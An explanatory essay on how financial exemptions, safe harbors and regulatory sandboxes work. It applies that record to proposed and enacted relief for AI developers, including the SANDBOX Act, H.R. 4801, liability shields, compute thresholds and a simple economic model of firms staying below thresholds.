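# What financial exemptions and sandboxes predict about safe harbors for AI developers

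## How exemptions, safe harbors and sandboxes work in finance

Exemptions, safe harbors and regulatory sandboxes free some firms, on certain conditions, from rules that bind everyone else. Regulation D, the main American exemption for private sales of securities, dates from 1982, so researchers have had more than four decades to study how firms used it. Lawmakers are now proposing similar relief for AI developers and have enacted a few programs, but these are too new to have much of a record. The longer record in finance is therefore the natural place to look for signs of which versions firms will use well and which they will abuse.

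### The default rule

A security is a share, a bond or some other stake that people buy in the hope of a return from a business that others run. A US company may not offer or sell one unless it registers the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates these markets, or qualifies for an exemption. To register, the company must publish detailed information about its accounts, its risks and its managers' records, which SEC staff can question before any sale. For a small company, legal and accounting fees can take a large part of the money it hopes to raise.

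This is why exemptions exist. The SEC's *Exempt Offerings* (2024) covers most of them: private sales under Regulation D, crowdfunding of up to $5 million through a website, small public offerings of up to $75 million under Regulation A, sales within a single state, and shares that a company gives its staff as pay.

### What each device removes

An exemption removes a duty. Rule 504 of Regulation D, for instance, lets certain companies sell up to $10 million of securities in any 12-month period without registering them, to any number and type of buyer, with no specific disclosures required. The registration rule doesn't apply to these sales, so a company that uses the exemption hasn't broken it. The exemption covers only the company's sale, so a buyer who later wants to resell the securities needs a separate exemption.

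A safe harbor removes legal risk. The Securities Act of 1933 exempts sales that do not involve "any public offering", a phrase so vague that a company selling to forty acquaintances could spend years arguing over whether its sale qualified. Rule 506 of Regulation D removes that doubt by treating any sale that meets its listed conditions as non-public (*Exemption for limited offers and sales without regard to dollar amount*, in the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated edition of federal rules). According to the eCFR's *Regulation D*, a company that falls short of Rule 506(b) can still argue that the statute exempts its sale, with no presumption against it. Rule 506 is therefore both an exemption and a safe harbor, which helps explain why people use the two terms loosely.

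The larger safe harbor contains a smaller one. Companies that advertise their offering under Rule 506(c) must take "reasonable steps" to verify that every buyer is wealthy or expert enough. A company meets this requirement for a buyer if it reviews the buyer's last two years of tax forms and gets a written statement about this year's income, unless it knows that the buyer does not qualify.

With an affirmative defense, the accused must raise the point and prove it. The standard example is the insider trading rule in the eCFR, *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*. An executive who trades while aware of important secret news is presumed to be trading on that news. To use the defense, the executive must prove that he or she adopted a written trading plan before learning the news, that the plan fixed the amount, price and date (or gave a formula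 for them, or left the executive no further influence), and that the trade followed the plan. Directors and officers must also have waited at least 90 days after adopting the plan before trading, and must have certified that they adopted it in good faith. An executive who cannot produce the evidence loses the defense, even if he or she met all the conditions.

Immunity is stronger than any of these because it stops the claim itself. A court that finds a foreign diplomat immune does not consider whether the diplomat did anything wrong. Regulation D does not grant immunity, and investors do sue companies that sold them securities under it.

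Waivers and no-action letters relieve one named party. Regulation D, for example, excludes people with certain past violations, but the SEC can waive the bar if they show good cause. According to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Exempt Offerings*, a company negotiating a settlement can submit a draft waiver request early, so that the waiver takes effect at the same time as the court order that would otherwise trigger the bar. A no-action letter is weaker than a waiver. Someone unsure whether a plan would break the law describes it to SEC staff, who may reply that they would not recommend enforcement on those facts. According to the SEC's *No Action Letters*, staff sometimes let others in a similar position rely on the letter, and they reserve the right to change their minds.

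In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected firms test products on real customers for a limited time, under supervision and with some rules adjusted. The amount of relief varies, and the British sandbox offers less than its name suggests. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, states in *Regulatory Sandbox* that the program is "not regulatory exempt". A firm that needs authorisation must still obtain it, though the authorisation is restricted to the agreed test. The FCA can then waive or modify its own rules, but not national or international law. If neither a waiver nor formal guidance is suitable, it can issue a letter promising not to take enforcement action. The letter lasts only as long as the test and does not change the firm's liabilities to consumers.

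Regulators also combine these devices. A 2026 SEC proposal on crypto assets includes two offering exemptions and a safe harbor. According to Covington's *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026), the safe harbor would exclude a qualifying asset from the legal definition of a security. This would go further than an exemption from registration because it would remove every duty that depends on that definition.

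### A startup that raises $1 million

Suppose three founders of a software company want to raise $1 million from ten accredited investors, people whom US rules treat as able to bear the risk without full disclosure. An individual usually qualifies by having an income above $200,000 in each of the last two years ($300,000 with a spouse), or a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home. The founders have three routes under Regulation D.

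| Route | Most the company may raise | Who may buy | Information it must give buyers | State registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 504 | $10 million in 12 months | Anyone | None prescribed | May apply |
| Rule 506(b) | No limit | Any number of accredited investors, plus up to 35 others in 90 days | None prescribed for accredited investors; financial statements and more for the others | Does not apply |
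| Rule 506(c) | No limit | Accredited investors only, after verification | None prescribed | Does not apply |

They choose Rule 506(b), the route for companies that do not advertise, which lets them skip federal registration, the prospectus and state registration. They don't have to write an offering memorandum, and if they do, most likely no regulator will review it.

Companies that use the exemption must still file Form D, a short notice about the company, its managers and promoters, and the offering, within 15 days of the first sale. They must check that nobody central to the deal, including any promoter or any holder of 20% of the votes, has a disqualifying record. States can still require a notice and a fee. Investors generally cannot resell their securities for at least a year. If a founder wants to let an aunt with modest savings invest, the company must reasonably believe that she,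 or someone advising her, can evaluate the investment, and must give her financial statements before she pays. If the company fails to meet the conditions, buyers may be able to return their securities and get their money back.

The founders remain liable for fraud even when the offering is exempt. If one of them tells investors that a hospital chain has signed a contract when it has only asked for a demonstration, the exemption is no defense. This applies to spoken and written statements, and the company is also liable for what others say on its behalf. Leaving out a fact can also be fraud if the omission makes the rest misleading. The government can bring criminal, civil or administrative proceedings, and investors can sue under some of the same laws. The SEC's investor bulletin *Private Placements under Regulation D* describes the agency's case against Advanced Equities, a broker that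 allegedly told investors an energy company had more than $2 billion of orders when the figure had never exceeded $42 million.

The exemption changes when buyers are protected. Registration gives them the facts before they pay, while antifraud liability, the responsibility for deceiving others, applies only afterwards. By then, the SEC acknowledges in its bulletin, the money may be impossible to recover.

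### The features that vary

Two exemptions, two safe harbors or two sandboxes can work very differently. Eight features account for most of the difference, and the studies of financial exemptions provide some evidence on each.

- Who may enter. Regulation D mostly screens the buyers. The UK sandbox screens the firms, and the FCA asks whether a proposal is in scope, is a genuine innovation, benefits consumers, is ready to test and needs the regulator's support. Gates can also widen. In September 2026 the SEC (2026) asked for comment on letting people become accredited investors by passing an exam.
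- Size limits. A threshold is the size at which a duty begins to apply, and thresholds tend to move. US crowdfunding began with a limit of $1 million, which Alois (2026), in *There Are Other Changes Needed If Reg CF Funding Cap Is Raised*, calls unworkable. The SEC raised it to $5 million in 2020, and the industry now wants $20 million.
- What the firm must report. Form D asks for little. The startup exemption in the SEC's crypto proposal would require no financial statements at all.
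- Who inspects. For most private sales, nobody does. A firm in the UK sandbox has a case manager, while a crowdfunding company must sell through a registered broker or portal, which puts a private gatekeeper between it and the public.
- What liability remains. Financial exemptions nearly always leave antifraud liability in force. Lawmakers could choose otherwise, and this is the feature on which the devices differ most in kind.
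- Whom the rule bars. Under Rule 506 a bad-actor disqualification covers, among others, anyone with a securities conviction in the past ten years (five for the company itself). Convictions from before September 23, 2013 require only disclosure.
- When relief ends. Regulation D has no end date. A sunset clause, by contrast, ends a rule or privilege on a set day unless someone renews it. Time limits can also apply to each user: Dudek, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings*, describe the proposed startup exemption as allowing a company $5 million over four years.
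- Who can revoke it. A company needs no permission to use Regulation D, so there is no permission to withdraw. It can still lose the exemption, even while technically complying, if the sale is part of a scheme to evade registration. The SEC can suspend a company's Regulation A exemption by order, and its staff can abandon a position they took in a no-action letter.

### Three outcomes, all hard to count

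Researchers usually judge whether an exemption worked by looking at fraud, business failure, or compliance with the exemption's conditions. Each measure has a flaw that tends to be worse among exempt firms than among registered ones.

Fraud is the most serious outcome and the hardest to measure, because researchers can count only the cases that someone caught. Suppose 1,000 registered firms and 1,000 exempt firms each commit 50 frauds. If regulators catch 40% of the frauds among registered firms, which file accounts every quarter, and 10% among exempt firms, which file almost nothing, they will record 20 frauds in the first group and 5 in the second. Registered firms will appear to commit four times as much fraud, even though the true numbers are equal. Comparisons over time can also mislead. If a regulator hires more investigators, recorded fraud may rise while actual fraud falls.

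Failure is easier to observe, at least when a company files for bankruptcy, but many small companies close without filing. Young firms also often fail honestly, because the product did not work or nobody wanted it, and the point of letting startups raise money cheaply is to fund ventures that may not survive. A high failure rate could therefore mean that an exemption attracts fraudsters, or equally that it is working as intended. Registered companies are also usually older and larger than exempt ones, so comparing the two groups' failure rates directly reveals little about the effect of the exemption.

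Of the three, compliance is harder to measure than it sounds, because there is little record of whether firms met the conditions of Regulation D. Form D is a notice, and it does not prove that the buyers were accredited or that nobody advertised. The SEC acknowledges in its bulletin for investors that some companies never file it, and any dataset built on the filings omits those companies. They are probably not a random sample, because a company careless or dishonest enough to skip a free form is more likely than most to have skipped other requirements.

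### Telling the rule apart from the firms

That last problem is an example of selection bias, the error that arises when the cases studied differ systematically from those left out. It affects exemptions because firms choose whether to use them, and sandboxes even more because regulators also choose among the firms that apply. Suppose 100 firms apply to a sandbox and the regulator admits the 30 that are best prepared. Three years later, 24 of the 30 (80%) are still in business, compared with 35 of the 70 it turned away (50%). The sandbox may have helped its firms survive, or the regulator may have picked firms that would have survived anyway.

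One common remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in a similar, unaffected group. In an invented example, a regulator raises the crowdfunding limit, and the share of crowdfunded companies that fail within three years rises from 20% to 26%. That increase might reflect the new limit or a bad economy. Over the same years, the share rises from 18% to 22% among similar companies using another exemption, whose limit did not change. Because these companies face the same economy, their four-point increase is an estimate of what would have happened to the crowdfunded companies without the higher limit. The remaining two points are the estimated effect of the rule.

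Difference-in-differences assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel had the rule not changed, though they need not start out alike. Nobody can observe this directly, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. Firms that switch groups can also distort the comparison, and a higher limit encourages switching. Larger companies that used to raise money elsewhere may turn to crowdfunding and change the average, even if no firm otherwise behaves differently. The results also depend on how well the study measures its outcome. If a new rule reduces the number of documents that firms file, and regulators catch less fraud as a result, even a careful study of enforcement cases can show a fall in fraud that never happened.

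## Safe harbors and sandboxes for AI developers, proposed and in force

Regulation D is valuable because companies would otherwise have to register. Congress has imposed no comparable duty on American AI developers to register a model or get approval before releasing one, and bills that would impose safety duties have stalled. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two of them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from the same month that would create a duty of care for AI firms but override state AI laws.

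Relief for AI developers mostly takes three forms. Some schemes suspend older rules on lending, medicine or transport that an AI product would otherwise break. Some limit what injured people can win in court, and some spare smaller developers the new duties that the European Union and California have created.

### Waivers under the SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750) on September 10, 2025. It would let companies apply for temporary relief from federal regulations that stand in the way of an AI product. The bill went that day to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, but the *S. 2750* page on Legisletter, a bill tracker, showed no further action as of May 2026. Opponents were still arguing against the bill on September 22, 2026, when the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a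 Trojan Horse*.

Under the proposed SANDBOX Act (S. 2750), companies could seek relief from almost any federal regulation or guidance document, including regulations that Congress ordered an agency to write (AGORA, *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025*, 2025). The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would run the program. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) points out that companies would still have to follow federal statutes and state laws.

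A lender might want to use a model that predicts defaults well but gives no usable reasons for refusing an applicant. Kraus reports that the US Chamber of Commerce has asked the government to relax the rule that lenders must explain refusals. To get the rule waived under the bill, the lender would apply to OSTP, naming the rule and describing the benefits, the foreseeable risks and its plan for reducing them. OSTP would have 14 days to pass the application to the agency that enforces the rule, and the agency would have 90 days to decide, extendable once by 30 days. If the agency approved, all three would sign an agreement on the terms. For the next two years, no agency could penalize the lender for breaking the waived rule as long as the lender kept to the agreement.

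Even then, the lender might still have to give people specific reasons for a refusal, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the statute behind the rule, itself requires this and OSTP could not waive a statute. The same limit would apply wherever Congress wrote a duty into law and left an agency only the details.

If an agency misses its deadline, OSTP must presume that the agency does not object, and it "may proceed with the application". This is weaker than automatic approval because OSTP could still decline, but an agency could lose control of its own rule because it lacked the staff to respond in time.

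If an agency refuses an application, the applicant may appeal to OSTP, which has 60 days to decide. OSTP can approve the application over the agency's objection if it explains in writing how the applicant has met the agency's concerns. The bill's list of decisions that people can challenge in court includes agency decisions, renewals and revocations, but does not name OSTP overrides.

OSTP could also file its own applications to waive any rule if it thought the waiver would advance AI. If an agency refused, Kraus notes, OSTP could appeal and then decide its own appeal. Once OSTP had won such a waiver, any company could apply to use it by signing an agreement, so the waiver would in effect exempt a class of firms rather than a single firm.

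Each waiver lasts two years, and a company can renew it four times, for 10 years in all. OSTP must grant a renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has failed to correct a breach of its agreement. The agency that wrote the rule has no vote on renewals. The program ends 12 years after it starts.

Companies would report to OSTP three times in the first two years and again near the end of each renewal. The reports would cover the number of consumers reached, unexpected risks, any harm, and what the company did to repair it. A company would also have to report a harmful incident within 72 hours after it occurs, so a company that discovers harm a week later would already have missed the deadline.

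Only OSTP can revoke a waiver, only for a breach of the agreement, and only after giving the company at least 30 days to fix the breach. If a product injured people while its maker was complying with the agreement, no one would have an express power to end the waiver early. However, the waiver protects a company from enforcement only while it complies, so an agency could act on a breach without waiting for OSTP.

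The bill lacks two features found in financial regulation. Applicants must describe any criminal convictions of the company, its senior managers and its directors, but no conviction disqualifies them, whereas Rule 506 bars people with certain records. The bill also does not cap customers or revenue. It allows companies to serve consumers "on a limited basis", and the agreement sets the limit.

### The argument over the bill's text

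Supporters argue that the bill removes rules not written with AI in mind while still holding companies accountable. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, Cruz presents the bill as a way to stay ahead of China while "mitigating any health or consumer risks". The announcement lists the Chamber of Commerce, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Abundance Institute among the backers. It also cites the spread of financial sandboxes to more than fifty countries, which is evidence of their popularity but not of their results.

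The complaint about outdated rules is partly justified. Kraus gives the example of transport regulations that assume a human operator, which could slow the arrival of driverless cars, drones and ships. The Business Roundtable, a lobby of large companies, wants generative AI kept out of guidance that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011 on banks' use of quantitative models. But Kraus also says that self-driving cars arguably need new standards, and the bill does nothing to encourage agencies to modify a rule before they waive it.

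The claim about accountability is partly right. Companies would have to publish a notice that they are in the program, that the product may not work as intended and that they can still face civil suits. The bill protects consumers' existing right to sue for actual damages or for an equitable remedy, such as a court order to stop the conduct. It does not mention punitive damages or the fixed sums that some statutes award, which often make a small claim worth a lawyer's time.

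The bill would leave federal statutes, state law and most private suits in place, so Public Citizen, a consumer group, goes too far when it objects that the bill "guts basic consumer protections" and lets companies avoid accountability. The group has a stronger case about protection before anyone is hurt. Agencies would weigh an applicant's benefits against three risks: harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. The bill defines the risk of economic damage as likely "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, a test poorly suited to software that mostly moves money and information. The list of risks omits discrimination, privacy and national security.

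In *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, Goodwin, policy director at the Center for Progressive Reform, worries more about who decides, arguing that a White House office with the power to exempt individual businesses will grant exemptions as political favors. The proposal's text gives this worry some support. The program's stated purposes are AI development, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation, with no mention of consumer protection, and the office that decides on waivers also hears the appeals. But OSTP would have to name every company that received a waiver in a yearly report to Congress, along with the rules waived and any harm to the public, so there would at least be a record of any favoritism.

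Critics also object to the length, arguing in a letter published by the screenwriters' union WGA (2025) that ten years is far more time than a pilot could need. This is one of the better objections, because renewal is the default. A company that had learned all it could from a test in year two would have no reason to stop, and OSTP would have few grounds to refuse renewal.

The Center for American Progress calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The bill's most far-reaching clause would require OSTP to send Congress a yearly list of rules to repeal or amend. Congress could vote on the list through a fast track that avoids the Senate filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills. The list is supposed to draw on companies' experience of operating safely without the rules under waivers. But OSTP may also include any rule it thinks Congress should repeal,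 "for any reason", even if no company has tested operating without it. For the rules that companies did test, selection bias would still weaken the evidence.

The SANDBOX Act has drawn opposition from both sides of politics. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Joint Letter to Congress Opposing the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750)*, dozens of public interest groups objected to the bill's effects on safety and the environment. *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025), from the National Taxpayers Union, which favors low taxes and light regulation, calls for better-designed AI sandboxes.

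### AI sandboxes at financial regulators

A second federal proposal, the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act (H.R. 4801), has gone further. It would have each federal financial regulator run an "AI Innovation Lab". Republican and Democratic members introduced it together in July 2025, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Chairman Hill Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Promote Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*. The committee approved it 33 to 19 on May 13, 2026, according to ACA International (2026), the debt collectors' trade association. It reported the bill to the full House on June 24, according to U.S. Congress' *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2026).

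Senators put a companion version into the Clarity Act, a large bill on crypto markets. A September 15 vote to begin debate on that bill failed 49 to 50, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026), and senators have not voted on the bill itself. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) attributes the failure to Democrats and a handful of Republicans. They opposed the crypto provisions, so the vote is weak evidence of how much support the AI sandbox has.

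As introduced, the U.S. Congress' *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025) would cover only firms that a federal financial regulator already oversees. A bank that wanted to test an AI product would name the regulation that stood in the way and propose an "alternative compliance strategy", its own substitute for the rule. If the bank showed that it "more likely than not" met the bill's criteria, the regulator would have to approve the proposal. During the test, the regulator could enforce the rule only as the strategy specified.

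The regulator would have 120 days to decide and could take another 120. If it still had not decided, the application would "automatically be deemed approved". If it refused the application, it could take no enforcement action over the proposed project for 30 days. Every test would last at least a year, and the firm would propose the end date.

Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of more than 200 civil rights, consumer, labor and other groups, published the fullest criticism, *Sandbox or Quicksand* (Woodall 2026), in August. Woodall calls the approval process a rubber stamp that lets companies pick their own deregulation. The approval standard supports the charge, because a regulator that saw a 45% chance that a project would miss the criteria would still have to approve it, even though the model might change after the test began.

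Woodall's claim that regulators could not impose the limits they need is less convincing. The introduced text lets the regulator attach "any additional limitations or conditions", and an agency that wanted a strict test could probably use this clause to get one. Woodall acknowledges similar words in the later versions but dismisses them. Woodall also doubts that the present regulators would want a strict test, which is a separate problem that no change to the text would fix.

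The criticism of the emergency powers is stronger. Regulators could ask a court to stop a project that presented "immediate danger to consumers or investors", a phrase that Woodall says appears in no other federal financial law. The amended House version, unlike the Senate version, also lets them order a halt without a court, but only once a project is causing "unmitigable or irreparable" harm. Regulators might not notice the danger in advance, because a firm could propose a strategy that left out routine supervision. Both versions preserve enforcement against fraud and unsafe or unsound practices, but Woodall argues that regulators need supervision to find them.

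The definition of an eligible project may also create a perverse incentive, because a project must make "substantial use" of AI and the bill does not define "substantial". Lenders have used automated credit scoring for years while complying with the ordinary rules. Woodall argues that they could relabel it as an AI test and ask for relief, and that other firms would have a reason to add AI to products just to qualify.

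Representative French Hill, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that regulators and innovators must be able to "learn together". Under the bill, the regulators' yearly reports to Congress could contain combined findings but not the names of the participating firms, so outside researchers would have no way to match waivers with later complaints, enforcement cases or bank failures. The SANDBOX Act, though broad, would be much easier to study.

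### Relief from lawsuits

Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits without changing regulations. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, covers AI products that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use in their work. Suppose a doctor relies on an AI system that misses a tumor, and the patient sues both the doctor and the developer. Under the bill, the doctor would remain liable, but the developer would be immune if it had published a model card (a summary of how the system performs) and the specification that governs the system's behavior, and had warned professionals about known failures. The developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly or failed to update the documents within 30 days of discovering a new kind of failure.

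The logic resembles that of the accredited investor exemption, but an accredited investor who makes a mistake loses his or her own money, while a doctor's mistake first harms a patient who never read the model card.

Under California's SB 813, from 2025, the state would designate private bodies to certify AI models. Later proposals call these bodies independent verification organizations. A developer with a certified model would gain a defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage. By contrast, a company that sells through a crowdfunding portal gains no defense against fraud claims.

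Illinois's SB 3444, from 2026, would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for catastrophes, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people or $1 billion in damage, if they had published their safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Ordinary negligence would not be enough to make them liable. The bill is close to the reverse of Regulation D, because it would require disclosure and remove much of the responsibility for harm.

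The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, it would keep general state laws, state rules on how companies deploy and use AI, and common-law remedies such as negligence claims. Injured people could still sue a developer, but states could not require precautions in advance.

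### Texas and the defense for following a standard

Texas already has a defense of this kind in force. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, prohibits a short list of uses, such as developing AI with the intent to incite self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company can escape liability if it discovers a violation itself through means such as feedback or adversarial testing, in which people try to make the system misbehave. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with the generative AI risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, or with another recognized framework.

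To use the defense, a company must therefore have found the problem as well as followed the framework, which rewards companies for looking for problems. Only the state attorney general can sue under the law, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. Since the prohibitions mostly depend on intent, a careful company would rarely need the defense.

### Size thresholds

Thresholds exempt every developer below them, without an application or agreement. The two most important for AI are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, starts at 10²⁶ operations. A developer that trained a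 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the European duties but not the Californian ones.

In the EU, a provider above the computing threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. Providers of smaller general-purpose models still have documentation duties. California's threshold has no such exceptions, but the state adds a revenue test. Any developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

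The revenue test spares a startup the cost of a full safety program, but revenue is a better measure of a company's ability to pay for one than of the danger its models pose. A company with $40 million in revenue and a generous investor could train a model as capable as a large rival's and have to tell the public less about it.

### Schemes already running

Utah has gone furthest with individual agreements. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created by the legislature in 2024, can offer companies reduced fines, time to correct violations and other tailored terms while they test a product. The state already lets one company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for patients with chronic conditions.

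On October 5, 2026, Utah began a bolder pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions", October 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

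Unlike a fixed expiry date, this design ties oversight to experience, but the number of cases reviewed is small. If physicians find no serious errors among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (the usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is three divided by the number of cases). After 500 clean cases, the limit falls to about 0.6%. That may be low enough for acne creams, where most mistakes cause a rash, but it would not be for drugs with dangerous interactions. The pilot has run for two months, which is too short a time to show how often the system errs once physicians stop checking every case.

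Texas's AI law also created a sandbox, which lets a company test a system for up to 36 months without certain state licenses. Participants must report every quarter on performance, risks and consumer feedback, and they must still obey the AI law's prohibitions.

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one AI sandbox. The original deadline was August 2, 2026, but the European Commission reopened the Act's timetable in November 2025 with a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A company that follows the agreed test plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines under the Act, though it stays liable for damage to others. The authority can suspend a test if it finds significant risks that the company cannot reduce.

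Britain has adopted AI sandboxes one sector at a time. Its medicines regulator has run one for AI medical devices, the AI Airlock, since 2024. In October 2025 the government proposed an AI Growth Lab that would let companies in several industries test products under temporarily modified rules.

Kraus adds Spain, Brazil and Singapore to the list of places with AI sandboxes running or planned, but gives no figures on participants, incidents or what happened to firms after they left. An evaluation would need those figures, and some schemes are more likely than others to produce them.

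| Scheme | What it removes | Who qualifies | What they report | When it ends | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act (in committee) | Enforcement of named federal regulations | Companies with a US business, or plans for one | Harm within 72 hours; periodic reports | After 2 years, renewable to 10; program closes after 12 | OSTP, for breach of the agreement |
| H.R. 4801 as introduced (later reported to the House) | Enforcement of a named financial regulation, except through the firm's substitute | Firms under a federal financial regulator | Terms vary; public reports omit firms' names | On an agreed date, at least 1 year away | A court, at the regulator's request |
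| RISE Act (introduced 2025) | Civil liability for errors when professionals use the product | Developers that publish set documents | Model card, specification, known failures | No fixed date; late updates forfeit protection | A court can find the conditions unmet |
| California SB 813 (introduced 2025) | Some liability for injury and property damage | Developers with certified models | Information the certifier needs | When the certificate lapses | The certifier |
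| Texas defense (in force) | Liability for violations the company finds itself | Companies that test, seek feedback or follow a recognized framework | Nothing routine; the attorney general can demand records | No end date | A court can reject the defense |
| Texas sandbox (in force) | Certain state licenses and rules | Approved applicants | Quarterly reports | After 36 months, unless extended | The state agency that runs it |
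| Utah agreements (in force) | Some fines and penalties, as agreed | Companies able to run and monitor a test | Incidents that harm consumers | After 12 months, renewable once, under the 2024 law | The state AI office |
| EU Article 57 sandboxes | Administrative fines, for good-faith participants | Providers that the national authority admits | Results, under the test plan | When the agreed test period ends | The national authority |
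| EU AI Act threshold | Systemic-risk duties | Models below 10²⁵ operations | Notice to the Commission on crossing | When a model crosses the line | The Commission can designate smaller models |
| California SB 53 thresholds (in force) | All duties below 10²⁶ operations; some below $500 million in revenue | Any developer under the line | Nothing below 10²⁶; incidents and release reports above it | When the developer crosses the line | Only the legislature |

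## Economic theory of exemptions, and firms that stay below the threshold

The economic case for size thresholds, such as those that spare smaller AI developers in the EU and California, is that much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for any firm. Small and large firms alike must write policies, install software and pay auditors. The harm the rule prevents, however, usually grows with the firm. Below some size, the cost of compliance exceeds the harm prevented, so society gains by exempting the firm.

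The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, placed a proportionally heavier burden on small companies. Section 404 requires public companies to assess their internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and theft out of the accounts. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reports that among companies that filed reports on these controls in 2004, median audit fees were 1.14% of revenue for those worth up to $75 million and 0.13% for those worth more than $1 billion. Among companies that filed no such report, the fees were 0.79% and 0.07%, so the act widened a gap that already existed.

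Newer figures show the same pattern. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, cites a 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). Companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on internal compliance work, and those above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million.

### Why a firm might stay small

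Suppose a firm of size q earns a yearly profit of aq − q², where a is higher for more productive firms. Without regulation, it grows to a/2, its natural size, and earns a²/4. A regulator then introduces a rule that applies to firms of size 8 or more and costs each of them 5 a year to follow.

A firm with a natural size above 8 can grow to that size and pay the 5, or stay just under 8 and earn about 8a − 64. Staying under 8 costs it a²/4 − (8a − 64) = (a/2 − 8)², the square of the distance between its natural size and the threshold. The firm will stay under as long as this is less than 5, which is true for natural sizes between 8 and about 10.2 (8 + √5).

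| Natural size | Profit if it grows and complies | Profit just under 8 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Exempt at its natural size, earns 49 | – | Stays at 7 |
| 9 | 76 | 80 | Holds at 8 |
| 10 | 95 | 96 | Holds at 8 |
| 11 | 116 | 112 | Grows to 11 and complies |
| 14 | 191 | 160 | Grows to 14 and complies |

As a result, firms cluster just under 8, which economists call "bunching", and there are no firms between 8 and 10.2. The firm with a natural size of 10 shrinks by a fifth to gain only 1, because it saves 5 in compliance costs but loses 4 in profit.

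If the cost of compliance doubles from 5 to 10, firms with natural sizes up to about 11.2 limit their size to stay below the threshold. The range of firms that do this grows with the square root of the cost, so it doubles only when the cost quadruples to 20.

Raising the threshold lets some firms grow and leads others to shrink. If the regulator raises it from 8 to 12, the firm with a natural size of 10 can grow to 10, and the firm at 11 stops paying for compliance. But the firm at 14, which used to comply, now earns 192 by shrinking to 12 and 191 by staying at 14, so it shrinks. If the threshold rises to 100, the range of natural sizes at which firms stay small to avoid the rule is just as wide (100 to 102.2), but those firms give up at most about 2% of their size, compared with 22% at the threshold of 8. A higher threshold distorts growth less but exempts much bigger firms.

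### Kaplow's model

The example so far leaves out the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, puts harm at the center. The model has firms of differing productivity, which the regulator cannot observe. Each unit that an exempt firm produces harms outsiders, and each unit from a regulated firm harms them less, though still to some extent. Compliance costs a fixed sum plus an amount per unit. (The example keeps only the fixed sum.)

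Suppose exempt output does harm of 3 per unit and regulated output does 2. Applying the rule to a firm of size 4 prevents harm of 4 at a cost of 5, so the cost exceeds the benefit, while applying it to a firm of size 7 prevents harm of 7 at the same cost. This is the usual argument for exempting small firms, and it suggests a threshold of about 5. Kaplow objects that this kind of calculation treats the number and sizes of firms as fixed, when the rule and the exemption change both.

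An exemption affects which firms stay in the market. A firm with a natural size of 2 earns 4 a year, so it would close if it had to pay 5 for compliance. Under the exemption it stays open and does harm of 6, so society would be better off without it. The fixed cost of a rule can therefore benefit society by closing firms whose output is worth less than the harm it does, and an exemption removes that benefit.

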